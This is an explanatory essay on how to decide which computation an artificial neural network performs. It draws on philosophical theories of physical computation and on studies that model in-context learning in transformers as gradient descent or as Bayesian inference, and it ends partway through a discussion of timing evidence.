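# How to decide which computation an artificial neural network performs

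## What it means to say that a network performs a computation

An artificial neural network is a system of simple connected units that turns one list of numbers into another. These networks dominate present-day artificial intelligence, and cognitive scientists use them as models of minds and brains. Researchers often go beyond describing a network's inputs and outputs and claim that it performs a particular computation, such as adding two numbers, working out whether two shapes are the same, or carrying out gradient descent (a procedure that improves an estimate in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error). Someone who makes such a claim ascribes a computation to the network.

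Researchers disagree about which computations artificial networks perform, even though anyone who has a network's files can read and change every number in it. Oron Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) recounts a dispute between the philosophers Martin Roth and Gualtiero Piccinini about networks that multiply. Roth thought that the networks were executing a multiplication program, and Piccinini disagreed. Their dispute did not depend on the numbers inside the networks or on whether the answers were correct. Such questions are hard to settle partly because of the networks themselves and partly because the word "computes" has no agreed definition for physical things.

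### Units, weights and training

Every unit in a network has an activation, which is just a number, and every connection between two units has a weight, which is another number. A positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative one inhibits it. To find a unit's activation, one multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and puts the total through a fixed rule:

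$$a_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of a sending unit, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $f$ is the rule. The simplest rule is a threshold: the activation is 1 if the total exceeds a fixed value and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a unit with two inputs, a weight of 1 on each, and a threshold of 1.5 comes on when both inputs are 1 (a total of 2) but stays off when only one of them is (a total of 1). Many networks use smoother rules, so that activations can take any value in a range. Engineers usually arrange the units in layers, with an input layer, an output layer and often some "hidden" layers in between.

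Engineers train a large network instead of setting its weights by hand. They start from more or less arbitrary weights, feed in examples, compare the outputs with the ones they wanted, and let a learning procedure adjust each weight slightly to shrink the difference. They repeat this many times. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher in London, describes the result for a basic deep network (one with several layers) as a large set of input–output dispositions. That description fits how the network was made, because people chose the examples and the learning procedure, but there may be nobody who wrote down the steps from input to output, as the author of an ordinary program does.

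Most artificial networks are simulated on ordinary digital chips, but the claim that a network performs a computation is about the network rather than the chip. The chip computes if anything does, and Shagrir treats that as settled. He asks whether a physical system of units and connections, working as the network's description specifies, would reach its answer by computing. Someone who says "this network adds" is likewise talking about the units and weights, since the chip would be doing arithmetic whatever the network did.

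### Functions, algorithms and Marr's levels

A function pairs inputs with outputs. Multiplication, for example, pairs 23 and 14 with 322. An algorithm is a series of steps that produces those outputs, and one function can have many algorithms. One way to multiply 23 by 14 is to add the partial products 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230. Another is to start from zero and add 23 fourteen times. Both methods give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so the answers alone can't show which method produced them.

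Roth and Piccinini disagreed about whether a network executes a program if its weights are derived from that program, using a technique developed by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky and his colleagues. Roth held that a network with weights derived from the partial-products program multiplies by executing that program, and that weights derived from successive additions would make it execute successive additions instead. He held this even for a network that goes from input to output in a single step, because he thought the weights had to mirror how each part of the program depends on the others, and that the order of events in time didn't matter. Piccinini replied that such a network computes the function that the program defines without executing the program. Shagrir mostly sides with Piccinini, and adds that one could also derive the "weights" of a magnet from a program.

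The main question is whether a network must go through an algorithm's steps to run it, or only needs an internal arrangement that reflects them. Roth's networks were the easy case because someone knew which program their weights came from, whereas after ordinary training there is no such program to look up.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information, and cognitive scientists usually use his terms to sort out claims like these. At the computational level, one describes which function the system computes and why that function suits its task. At the algorithmic level, one describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps by which it gets from one to the other. At the implementational level, one describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr proposed, for instance,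 that the visual system finds edges by locating the points where brightness changes most steeply, which are the points where the second derivative of brightness across the image crosses zero. This is a claim at the computational level, and it is supported partly by the fact that steep changes in an image often mark the boundaries of objects. How the visual system calculates the derivative is a question at the algorithmic level, and which cells do it is a question at the implementational level.

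For a network, "it multiplies" is a claim at the top level, and "it multiplies by partial products" is a claim at the middle level. The top level's name is slightly unfortunate, since a claim about an algorithm is also a claim about computation. The weights and activations, which researchers can read directly, lie at or near the bottom level. Implementation is the relation between the bottom and middle levels that makes it true that a system carries out a particular algorithm.

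### What Turing's mathematics leaves open

Computer science has a precise theory of computation, but it doesn't settle what it means for a network to perform one. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing defined precisely which functions are computable by describing an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He modelled the machine on human computers, people who did calculations for a living. Mathematicians have since built a large theory on his work, covering which functions have an algorithm and how the number of steps grows with the size of the input.

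All of that concerns abstract objects. Richmond's *How Computation Explains* distinguishes algorithms for addition from the cash registers that implement them. Turing's theory is about the algorithms, so it doesn't explain what makes a piece of metal and plastic compute addition. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, makes a comparison that I find hard to improve on.

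 makes the same point with clouds. Someone looking at a photograph of the sky may wonder whether the number of clouds in it is prime. Number theory is no help until that person has decided what counts as one cloud, and no theorem bears on the decision. In the same way, once somebody has established that an object implements a certain abstract machine, Turing's mathematics yields a good deal about what the object can and cannot do. It gives no way of establishing that first fact.

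This hardly matters in practice for cash registers and laptops, because people designed them to compute and can say what each state of the circuit stands for. Nobody designed the brain, and trained networks are an intermediate case. Engineers designed their units and arithmetic, but not the algorithm (if there is one) that the weights implement after training.

Here, a "theory of computation" means an account of what makes a physical system compute, and compute one thing rather than another, although the phrase often refers to Turing's mathematics. Philosophers have proposed several such accounts. The task has been hard mainly because of an argument that even a rock performs every computation, since its physical states can be mapped onto the states of any computation.

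### The rock that adds 5 and 7

A natural first theory of computation is that a system performs a computation whenever its states can be mapped to the stages of that computation in the right order. On this view, a pocket calculator adds because its physical states correspond to numbers. When someone presses 5 and then 7, the calculator passes through states that correspond to 5 and 7 and ends in a state that corresponds to 12. Richmond thinks that most computer scientists would give roughly this account if asked.

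A rock is always changing, if only in temperature, so it was in a different physical state at each of the last three seconds. We can map the first state to 5, the second to 7 and the third to 12. The rock has then passed through states that correspond to 5, 7 and 12, in that order, so by the definition it has added 5 and 7. If the next sum also includes a 5, and the rock is by then in its fourth state, we can let 5 correspond to "the first state or the fourth". The same method works for any object whose state keeps changing, and for longer sums.

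In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that every ordinary physical object that never returns to exactly the same total state implements every finite machine without inputs and outputs. His example, as Shagrir presents it, is a machine that alternates between two states, P and Q, in the sequence PQPQPQP. A rock is in a different complete physical state at each minute from 12:00 to 12:06, and we can call these states $p_0$ to $p_6$. If we define a new state $a$ as "$p_0$ or $p_2$ or $p_4$ or $p_6$" and another, $b$, as "$p_1$ or $p_3$ or $p_5$", the rock alternates between $a$ and $b$ just as the machine alternates between P and Q. In 1992 the philosopher John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He gave no proof, but Jack Copeland later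 supplied one.

Stripped down, the triviality argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For almost any physical object and almost any computation, there is a mapping from the states of the object to the states of the computation.
2. If there is such a mapping, the object performs the computation.
3. So almost every object performs almost every computation.

Hardly anybody accepts the conclusion, and Putnam and Searle did not want it either. They used it to argue against the view that having a mind means performing the right computation, because on that view the rock would have a mind too.

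If the argument were right, it would cause problems well beyond the philosophy of mind. Richmond gives an example from colour vision. In some models the brain compares the signals from different types of cone cell in the eye, and in others it adds them. Scientists treat these models as rivals, but if the brain trivially did both, neither model could make distinctive predictions. Discovering what the brain computes would also be far easier than the history of the subject suggests, because finding a mapping takes no experiments. And an addition algorithm in the brain could not explain why people can do sums, because a rock would implement the same algorithm and still be unable to do them. Shagrir adds a problem for computer science. Programmers spend years looking for faster algorithms, but if the argument were right, any rock would already implement both the fast and the slow ones.

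### Three theories offered in reply

Most replies go after the second premise. They grant that mappings are cheap and require something more than a mapping.

David Chalmers argues that a system implements a computation only if its states cause one another in the pattern the computation specifies, including for transitions that never happen. The rock fails this test because, if the sum had been 5 and 8, nothing in the rock would have led it to a state for 13. Chalmers himself showed that this requirement isn't enough, since any object that contains a clock and a dial would still implement every finite machine without inputs. He therefore turned to machines whose overall state is a list of separate sub-states, each of which has to depend in the right way on the others. Few objects have that much internal structure, but a network's state is a list of this sort, with one activation for each unit.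 Critics answer that the account needs limits on which physical states can be grouped together, and Chalmers concedes that he cannot yet state those limits precisely. A similar problem arises for networks, because a researcher can also regroup their activations. Chalmers also accepts that a rock implements some very simple machine, perhaps with a single state, but this seems harmless, since a rock and a laptop would still implement different things. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) starts from the same causal view of computation and acknowledges that Piccinini and others reject it.

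Piccinini's theory, which he set out at length in 2015, defines computation in terms of mechanisms, which are sets of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. A computing mechanism has the function of transforming its inputs according to a rule, in the sense of "function" in which the heart has the function of pumping blood. The rule must also be medium-independent, which means that it depends only on certain differences within the inputs and not on their other physical properties. A logic circuit responds to high and low voltage and not to the colour of the wire, and one could build the same circuit from gears. Digestion is not computation, because it depends on particular chemicals. The planets do not compute either, because they have no function in the required sense. The theory does not appeal to representation, and Piccinini counts that as an advantage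 because philosophers have no agreed account of representation.

Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that medium independence cannot distinguish systems that compute from systems that don't. Suppose we establish it by observing that a system is sensitive to some properties of its input and not to others. Door locks and lawn sprinklers then qualify as computing systems. A lock, for example, ignores the key's colour, temperature and metal and responds to the heights along its edge, which is the lock's function. Suppose instead that medium independence comes from the definition of the rule, as it does with a digital computer, whose designers began with an abstract rule and then built something to follow it. Locks no longer qualify, but neither do brains, because natural systems have no such definitions. Piccinini wants to include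 brains and exclude locks, and Maley sees no single reading that does both. The objection seems strong, at least against the wording of Piccinini's theory. It also makes trained networks hard to classify, because somebody defined the rule for each unit, but nobody defined whatever rule the whole network came to follow.

Shagrir argues that a system computes only if its states represent something. Against Chalmers, he compares a network with a magnet. The network solves the n-queens puzzle, in which one places *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that none can take another. It has one unit for each square, with inhibitory connections between units whose queens could take each other, and it settles into a pattern that is a solution. Physicists had worked out the mathematics of such settling for spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials, and a spin glass can have the same abstract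 causal structure as the network. Yet the physicists who describe the network as computing do not describe the magnet that way. Shagrir's explanation is that the network's states represent something (queens on squares) and the magnet's don't. His full theory has three conditions: the system implements some formal structure, its states represent things in some domain, and its input–output function preserves relations that hold in that domain. Maley defends a related view, in which a computer must manipulate the property that does the representing. If a row of voltages represents 86, changing the voltages can be computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not. All such theories have the weakness that Piccinini wanted to avoid, which is that applying them requires deciding whether a system's states represent anything, and this is contested for the inner activations of a trained network.

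### The same networks, different verdicts

These theories have led to different answers about whether neural networks compute, and Piccinini's own answer has changed. In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't* (2008), he argued that many networks compute, some classically (including ordinary digital computers, which he counted as very large networks of logic gates) and others non-classically. He held that other networks do not compute at all, and that brains may well be among them. He was using computer science's sense of computing, which he took to be the rule-governed manipulation of strings of digits, and a network whose activations vary continuously may contain no such strings. By 2015, Shagrir reports, Piccinini had widened his definition to include continuous quantities, so that every neural network computes.

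The same units, with the same weights, now counted as computing because a definition had changed, not because anyone had discovered something new about a network.

In 1991, Robert Cummins and Georg Schwarz raised the possibility that networks in general do not compute. They reasoned that a network with continuous activations probably follows a function that no Turing machine can compute, and that what it does is therefore not computation. Shagrir rejects both steps. Mathematicians have extended Turing's notion to continuous quantities, and these functions are very probably computable in the extended sense. Many researchers are also willing to speak of computing beyond Turing's limits. Shagrir also doubts that the distinction between digital and continuous determines whether a network computes. If we replaced the all-or-nothing units in the n-queens network with smoothly varying ones, nobody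 who works on such networks would say that it computed any less.

### Whether it computes, and which computation

Whether a network computes at all and which computation it performs are questions that can be answered on different grounds. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that nothing computes without representations, but that form alone determines which computation is performed, whatever the representations are about.

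The two-input unit described earlier, with its threshold of 1.5, shows the gap. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the unit gives "true" only when both inputs are true, so it computes "and". If 0 stands for "true" and 1 for "false", the unit gives "true" whenever at least one input is true, so it computes "or". The weights and activations are the same in both cases. Someone who is certain that the unit computes something must still say which of the two functions it computes, and why.

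Researchers who ask whether a trained network multiplies by partial products have normally assumed that the network computes something, and this assumption is probably safe. Chalmers includes neural networks among the formal structures that a physical system may implement, Piccinini now counts all neural networks as computing, and Shagrir thinks that they compute too. The researchers still need a separate reason to conclude that the network uses partial products rather than successive addition.

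They still have reason to take the philosophers seriously, though, because the triviality argument threatens the second question at least as much as the first. If a mapping is enough to show that a network performs a computation, then one can find both partial products and successive addition in the same network. For this sort of reason, Chalmers has argued that nobody can justify giving computation a basic role in cognitive science without first saying when a physical system implements a given computation. Richmond rejects this demand, arguing that computational concepts can be justified as tools for building models, whatever a computer turns out to be.

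Although the dispute about what computing is remains open, cognitive scientists already defend claims that a system performs a particular computation. They argue that the computation is a good model of the system, that it predicts what the system will do, that it explains how the system does it, or that its steps map onto the parts of a mechanism. Researchers can pursue all of these arguments for an artificial network with more access to its workings than anyone has to those of a brain. It is uncertain whether such arguments can settle which computation a network performs while the dispute continues.

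## Proposing a computation as a model of the network

One way to defend the claim that a system performs a computation is to offer the computation as a model of the system, much as an engineer offers equations as a model of a bridge. Richmond, who rejects the demand for a theory of computation, develops this defence for the brain. He treats computational descriptions of the brain as tools that cognitive scientists borrowed from people who work on computers.

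### Tools from another field

Scientists often borrow in this way. Engineers have applied the equations of fluid flow to traffic jams, and hospital teams have copied the routines of Formula 1 pit crews for handing patients over from surgery to intensive care. Richmond calls this domain transfer. The traffic engineers don't believe that traffic is a liquid, and they don't need a definition of "fluid". To understand why the equations help, we only need to know what they describe and what the engineers want to find out.

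Richmond argues that computer science meets two needs of cognitive science. Cognitive scientists want to explain how causes inside an organism produce suitable behaviour, so they need a formalism (a precise notation) for describing those causes. They also need concepts that help them ask questions and form hypotheses about the causes. A notation from particle physics might describe a brain very accurately, but it would be nearly useless for asking how people memorise a string of words.

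Computational formalisms suit the first need partly because they make it easy to leave things out. An electronics engineer calls a strong current "1" and a weak one "0", then ignores every other difference between currents. The formalisms also make it easy to describe a process in steps. In one model of colour vision, the brain sums the responses of different types of cone cell, weights the sums, adds and subtracts the results, and places the outcome in a three-dimensional space. The formalisms suit the second need because computer scientists know a lot about how many steps a procedure takes and how much accuracy it gives up for speed, and neuroscientists can ask the same questions about a brain. Some neuroscientists have looked for recurrent connections among neurons (connections that feed activity back to earlier stages) because they know what such connections do in artificial networks.

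Richmond's account concerns process models, which describe the steps by which a system produces its behaviour. Such a model has to get the steps right as well as the outputs, whereas a merely predictive model can leave the steps out, as some weather models do. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, pointed out that people can predict that a rabbit will come out of a magician's hat without understanding how it got there. They held that their own program, the Logic Theorist, explained human problem-solving only to the extent that it found solutions by the processes that people use.

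### Why the rock is not supposed to matter

The triviality argument, which concludes that a rock adds 5 and 7, is an objection to a definition of computing. Richmond offers no definition, so he thinks the argument doesn't apply to his view. But he considers a revised version, in which someone proposes a process model of the rock as adding 5 and 7, and calls the model correct because some mapping links the rock's successive states to the steps of the sum.

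Richmond answers that nobody treats scientific models this way. Neuroscientists would not accept a model of memory as confirmed just because there was *some* mapping from the brain to it. What a model represents about its target depends on whatever allows scientific models in general to represent things, and Richmond sees no special problem here for computational models. It also depends on what scientists already know. If a term in the model of memory stands for the strength of the connections between neurons, those connections must play the right causal role in memory, and some researchers doubt that they do.

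He answers three further objections more briefly:

- **Without a definition, nothing stops people from giving computational explanations of the weather.** Richmond has no complaint if the explanations help. He expects them to help mostly with systems that design or natural selection has shaped to turn inputs into suitable outputs, because computer scientists developed the tools for systems of that sort.
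- **Without a definition, it is unclear which explanations are computational.** He accepts that this is a matter of degree. Explanations of colour vision use ordinary arithmetic, for instance, but also borrow ideas about algorithms and the efficient coding of data.
- **One could add that whatever receives a successful computational explanation is thereby a computer.** He thinks the addition harmless but idle, and warns that it would make being a computer depend on people's goals and on the current state of knowledge.

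The reply about the rock seems right, but it depends on a judgement about which groupings of physical states count, because a process model has to describe the causes that are really there. Chalmers tried to put such a judgement into a definition, while Richmond leaves it to working scientists, who have a good deal of anatomy and physiology to guide them when they study the brain. A trained network offers nothing quite like that, since all its activations are equally easy to read and nothing marks some combinations of them as the important ones.

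Background knowledge can also fail to decide between two models. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir describes a logic gate that is ambiguous between "and" and "or", like the two-input unit described earlier. He connects it to a mechanical arm with touch sensors on its left and right sides. If a high voltage means pressure, "or" explains when the arm moves, but if a low voltage means pressure, "and" explains it. Shagrir uses this case as an objection to Frances Egan's view that a computational theory need not mention what a system's states represent in its particular task. In *Computational Externalism* (2024), Richmond argues that the brain's computational structure depends on its environment.

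So choosing a model does not always identify a single computation. If two models describe different causal steps, at most one can be accurate about those steps, whatever a researcher wants it for. If they describe the same steps in different terms, as with the gate, the better one is whichever helps more with the researcher's question, and the other may be better for a different question. Richmond can accept this, since he never claimed that a system has exactly one computation.

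### Whether computation depends on who is looking

Some philosophers go further than Richmond and hold that the observer's perspective is part of what it is to compute. Joe Dewhurst has argued that a mechanism has the function of computing only in contexts where this function helps to explain something. Paul Schweizer holds that computing is not an objective property of physical systems, and that people ascribe it when that is useful. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend a similar conclusion as part of an argument about consciousness. David Kaplan and Carl Craver require a model's parts to correspond to parts of a mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto reply that even under this rule, somebody must decide where the system ends, which differences between its states matter, and how to interpret them, and that the physical facts don't settle those decisions.

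The first of these decisions is usually easy for an artificial network, because its files list every unit and weight. Once a researcher combines activations into larger variables, the other two decisions are as open as they are for a brain.

Coelho Mollo begins his case against these views, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, by separating two senses of "perspective". A thin perspective is one person's interest, such as his own in treating his lamp as computing the identity function (the function whose output equals its input) to illustrate a point. If thin perspectives were enough, nearly everything would compute. A thick perspective includes a scientific community's theories, methods and standards. From a thick perspective, a computational description has to add to what people know, and it should suit a system that behaves reliably and flexibly and whose states people could in principle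 manipulate. Digestion doesn't count as computation from this perspective, because describing it that way adds nothing to physiology. Thick perspectives also allow for a system to make mistakes, because a research programme includes an idea of what the system is supposed to do.

He then presents a dilemma. Suppose a thick perspective reveals facts that would hold even if nobody were looking. If these are only facts about causes, the view is the same as Chalmers's, and if they include facts about what the system is for, it is the same as Piccinini's. Suppose instead that there are no such facts. Then it is hard to see why computational descriptions are so useful, and scientists are wrong to treat them as discoveries. Using computation to explain how brains produce observers would also be circular, because computation would itself depend on an observer.

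The circularity need not be a problem for studying artificial networks, because the observers are people, not the networks. The point about usefulness applies to networks as well as brains. If a description lets researchers predict what happens when they run a layer twice, the most likely reason is that the layer does something like what the description says. This objection does not apply to Richmond, because he thinks good process models describe real causes and only declines to say that having such causes amounts to being a computer.

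Piccinini's theory, which Coelho Mollo prefers, is harder to apply here. Engineers train a network to give good answers, which gives us an idea of what it is supposed to do, but they don't usually require it to reach those answers by a particular method. So if the network departs from a method that a researcher has proposed, this shows that the researcher needs a better model, rather than that the network has made a mistake.

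### A network already has one computational description

Richmond lists artificial neural networks among the formalisms that neuroscientists borrow. A neuroscientist who describes a brain area as a network of layers is proposing a model that may be wrong. The same description of an artificial network is true because its designers specified the layers and the rule for each unit.

A complete list of such a network's multiplications and additions already describes its causes, so no further formalism is needed for that. The list gives the output for any input, but it doesn't make clearer how the network uses, say, the third in a series of examples. Researchers still have to decide which shorter model to add and whether its steps match anything in the full list. A debate about how networks learn from examples shows what this involves.

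Transformers, the networks behind present-day language models, can learn a task from examples in their input. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a transformer predicts "Polish" as the most likely next word. Its weights don't change during this process. Researchers call this in-context learning and have modelled it both as gradient descent and as Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities based on evidence.

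### Learning from a prompt as gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied a task simple enough to write out in full. For each prompt, they drew ten hidden multipliers at random, so memorising the multipliers from training was no help. They showed a small transformer ten examples, each consisting of ten input numbers and an output, which they calculated by multiplying each input by its multiplier and adding the results. The network then had to give the output for an eleventh set of inputs.

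A person could solve this by gradient descent, starting from the guess that every multiplier is zero. After one step, the prediction for the new input is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and output of example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\eta$ (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up, which gives a large number when the lists are alike.

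Attention layers in a transformer compare the current item in the input with the other items, then add up information from them, giving more weight to those that match. The team removed the softmax, which turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1, and showed that the simplified layer, with suitable parameters, computes exactly this formula.

Suppose the task is to learn a single multiplier from the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3, and the learning rate is 0.3. The first step moves the guessed multiplier from 0 to 0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5, so the prediction is 4.5. The constructed layer subtracts from each example's output the part that this guess accounts for, without storing the 1.5 anywhere, so the examples become 1 → 0.5 and 2 → 1. A second layer applies the same rule to these remainders, which adds 0.375 to the multiplier and brings the prediction to 5.625,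 closer to the correct 6. This is a process model in Richmond's sense because it specifies what the activations between the layers should be.

The construction shows only that a transformer could work this way, so the team also trained single layers from scratch and compared them with one step of gradient descent. Their predictions agreed very closely on 10,000 new tasks. The team acknowledged that two different algorithms could still agree this closely, and ran three more tests. First, they corrected the trained weights for a difference in scale and averaged them with the constructed weights. The average performed as well as either set. Second, they gave the trained layer and gradient descent inputs from a wider range than in training, and both got worse in the same way. Third, they applied the trained layer repeatedly, with smaller steps, and its error fell just as the error of repeated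 gradient descent did.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a reason for the match by showing that a single simplified layer performs one step of gradient descent when its weights minimise its average error on data from linear models.

For one layer, then, the model is about as well supported as such models get. But the formula can also be read as a sum of the examples' outputs, each weighted by how closely its inputs match the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues note that this is closely connected to a family of statistical methods that predict by weighting nearby examples. Each term in the sum is the same on both readings, so no experiment on a single layer could favour one of them. The reason to prefer "gradient descent" is that it suggests a second layer should take another step.

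Plain gradient descent failed as a model here, because networks with several layers generally did better than gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant called GD++ described them well. Between steps, it also adjusts the example inputs, shrinking them along the directions in which they vary most, so that the next step makes better progress.

### Learning from a prompt as Bayesian inference

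Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the text on which a language model trains. Each document has some hidden theme or format, which they call a concept. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a network has to take account of which concept is likely, given the words so far. The same habit would serve it on a prompt:

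$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The prediction is an average of the predictions under each possible concept, weighted by how probable the prompt makes that concept. Adding examples to the prompt shifts the weight towards the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows, if the concepts are distinct enough and the network has fitted its training text perfectly.

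Their experiments used artificial text generated from five concepts, each a set of probabilities for moving between hidden states that produce the words. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, when its word order was random, and when the prompts used concepts absent from training. These results fit the theory, but they only show what the network's answers depend on and leave open how the network arrives at them. They describe their approach as "without an explicit inference algorithm".

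Xie and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and lacks the transformer's attention layers. The LSTMs also learned in context, so in-context learning does not require the steps specific to a transformer. With a 50-word vocabulary and 64 examples in the prompt, the LSTM was right about 96% of the time and a 12-layer transformer about 81%, although the transformer was slightly better at predicting ordinary text from the training source. This is awkward for the theory, because if in-context learning depended only on fitting the training text, two networks that fit it almost equally well should not differ by that much. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may resemble the process that generated the text, but they leave the question open.

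### Whether the two models compete

The two teams studied different tasks, but the Bayesian model also applies to the multipliers, which *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) treats as the hidden variable that a network has to infer. In von Oswald's task, a perfect reasoner who knew that the examples contained no errors could almost always work out all ten multipliers from ten examples and answer exactly. In the small example above, such a reasoner would need only 1 → 2 to answer 6, but a single layer answers 4.5. The Bayesian model therefore doesn't exactly describe the single layer's answers. The test with a wider range of inputs is further evidence of this, because the trained layer got worse, while a perfect reasoner would still answer exactly.

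The conflict mostly disappears with more layers. The five-layer network's error was close to zero, so its answers were nearly those of the perfect reasoner, and GD++ is a proposal about how it reached them. In Marr's terms, the Bayesian model then describes the function this network computes, and GD++ describes the algorithm it uses. The two descriptions fit together because training reduces the average squared error, and Bayesian predictions have the lowest possible average squared error. Training therefore moves a network of any design towards those predictions, as far as the design allows.

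Recent work mostly tries to combine the models or add new ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) presents both as theoretical perspectives on the same phenomenon. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a further variant of gradient descent, for classification tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises that the algorithm depends on the training data. If the training inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, a rule that rescales the directions accordingly can learn much faster from a typical prompt than plain gradient descent. The steps of such a rule incorporate knowledge about likely prompts, which makes it look more Bayesian. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes deep transformers as carrying out inference layer by layer in a way that adapts to the prompt, and argues that depth makes many algorithms possible besides gradient descent with rescaling.

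A network may not use the same algorithm on every input. *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026) reviews earlier results and reports that trained transformers can resemble different statistical methods depending on the network and the data, and that a single transformer can use different procedures for different prompts. If so, a claim about which algorithm a network uses needs to specify the inputs it covers.

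The term "gradient descent" is also used more loosely for the five-layer network. To match the network, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune ten numbers, a learning rate and an adjustment strength for each layer, so a close fit is less impressive than it was for one step. The averaging test had been the most direct comparison of the weights, but it no longer worked on this network with the simple correction they had used before. Almost all the evidence that five layers perform five steps of GD++ is that GD++ predicts what the network will do.

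## Testing the proposal by what it predicts

Prediction can also be the criterion itself. On this view, we should ascribe to a system whichever computation best predicts what it does, without separately establishing that it actually goes through the computation's steps. Psychologists have often worked this way, because they could measure what people and animals did long before they could record from many neurons at once.

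We need to amend the criterion before applying it to an artificial network, because no shorter description could be more accurate than the complete list of the network's multiplications and additions. Someone who says that a network performs gradient descent accepts some wrong predictions in exchange for a one-line description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why this trade-off can be worthwhile in "Real Patterns" (1991).

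### Dennett's real patterns

For Dennett, a pattern really exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point. His example is a picture made of black and white dots, which we can always describe by listing every dot. If the dots form regular bars, a much shorter description will do, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on". If a few stray dots spoil the bars, we can add a list of exceptions, and the total may still be shorter than the full list. With enough stray dots, the list of exceptions becomes as long as the full list, and there is no longer a pattern.

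Dennett applies the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A simple rule determines each cell's next state from the present states of the cell and its eight neighbours. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps, so a person who recognises a glider can predict where it will be without updating any cells. People can also build a computer out of Life cells, and Dennett imagines one that plays chess. We could predict its next move by updating an enormous number of cells, but looking for a good chess move is far quicker, though it will sometimes give the wrong answer. Dennett was mainly defending the practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, but a trained network presents much the same problem as his chess computer. We know the rule for every unit and want a less laborious way to predict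 what the network will do.

Dennett accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there may be no further fact about who is right. This can happen with networks. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider a network that judges whether two things are the same and gets one pair wrong. A simple algorithm for sameness mispredicts the network's answer for that pair, while a second algorithm that includes the exception predicts every answer. By their theory of implementation, the network strictly implements the second algorithm, but they suggest that habitually ascribing simpler algorithms may be more useful for making predictions. The simple algorithm also lets us call the network's answer for that pair a mistake.

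A more serious objection is that a description can predict well and still be wrong about causes. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters report in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* that some philosophers regard the algorithms of cognitive science as useful fictions of this kind, like Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre and still predicted where the planets would appear. But although Ptolemy's system predicted Venus's positions well, it got the planet's phases wrong, as Galileo found with a telescope. So before we can use the predictive criterion, we have to decide which predictions to test.

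### Predicting outputs

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to follow through every kind of test. A network learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and then add 2 (2x + 2), it might add 1 and then double (2(x + 1)), or it might have memorised four separate answers. All three proposals predict the four outputs perfectly.

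New inputs can help us rule out memorisation. Both rules give 12 for an input of 5, but there is no particular reason for a network that has only stored four answers to produce 12. This is why engineers keep back some examples during training and test the network on them afterwards. An input well outside the training range is a better test than one between two training examples. For an input of 2.5, the rules give 7, but so does a network that has memorised the answers for 2 and 3 and averages them.

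The expressions 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are equal for every number, so testing a network on new inputs cannot show which one it computes. Real networks only approximate the rule, and two networks might make different errors on unfamiliar inputs, but neither expression implies any particular errors. The same problem arises with multiplication by partial products and by successive addition. If outputs are the only data, the algorithms in each pair predict equally well, and a supporter of the predictive criterion must either accept that it cannot choose between them or find something other than outputs to predict.

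### Predicting time and effort

Psychologists have often tested such proposals by measuring how long people take to solve problems. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Nobody can observe a person's mental operations directly, so he used time as indirect evidence. If a program is strongly equivalent to a person, problems that take the program more steps should take the person more time.

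Timing people could settle which method they use to multiply. Successive addition requires 14 additions for 23 × 14 and 94 for 23 × 94, so the second problem should take several times as long. The partial-products method requires two partial products for each problem, so both should take about the same time.

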